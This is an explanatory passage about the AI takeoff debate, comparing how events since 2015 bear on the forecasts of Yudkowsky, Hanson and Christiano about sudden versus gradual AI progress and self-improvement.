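Yudkowsky and his critics have both said that events support them, though mostly before AI was doing much research. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he had predicted, and accepted that this meant he had been wrong too. He thought AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's second program for predicting the shapes of proteins) had refuted Hanson's expectations of specialised AI and smooth progress.

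Christiano told Yudkowsky in the same conversation that, to the extent that his views implied predictions for those years, the predictions seemed much more wrong than right. He thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated how far AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend. In 2022 Christiano added that his own picture, in which AI gradually automates ordinary research, looked better every year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were judging different parts of the record. Yudkowsky pointed to simple systems that suddenly became good at difficult tasks, while Christiano asked how useful AI would be before a takeoff. Yudkowsky has the better case against Hanson, who said in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, an estimate that now looks far too slow. Christiano has the better case about self-improvement, because the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 arrived gradually, as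 he described.

Yudkowsky's most confident prediction is still untested. By late 2021 he said he was sure of a FOOM only for AI well above John von Neumann's level, and less sure the further below that level an AI was.
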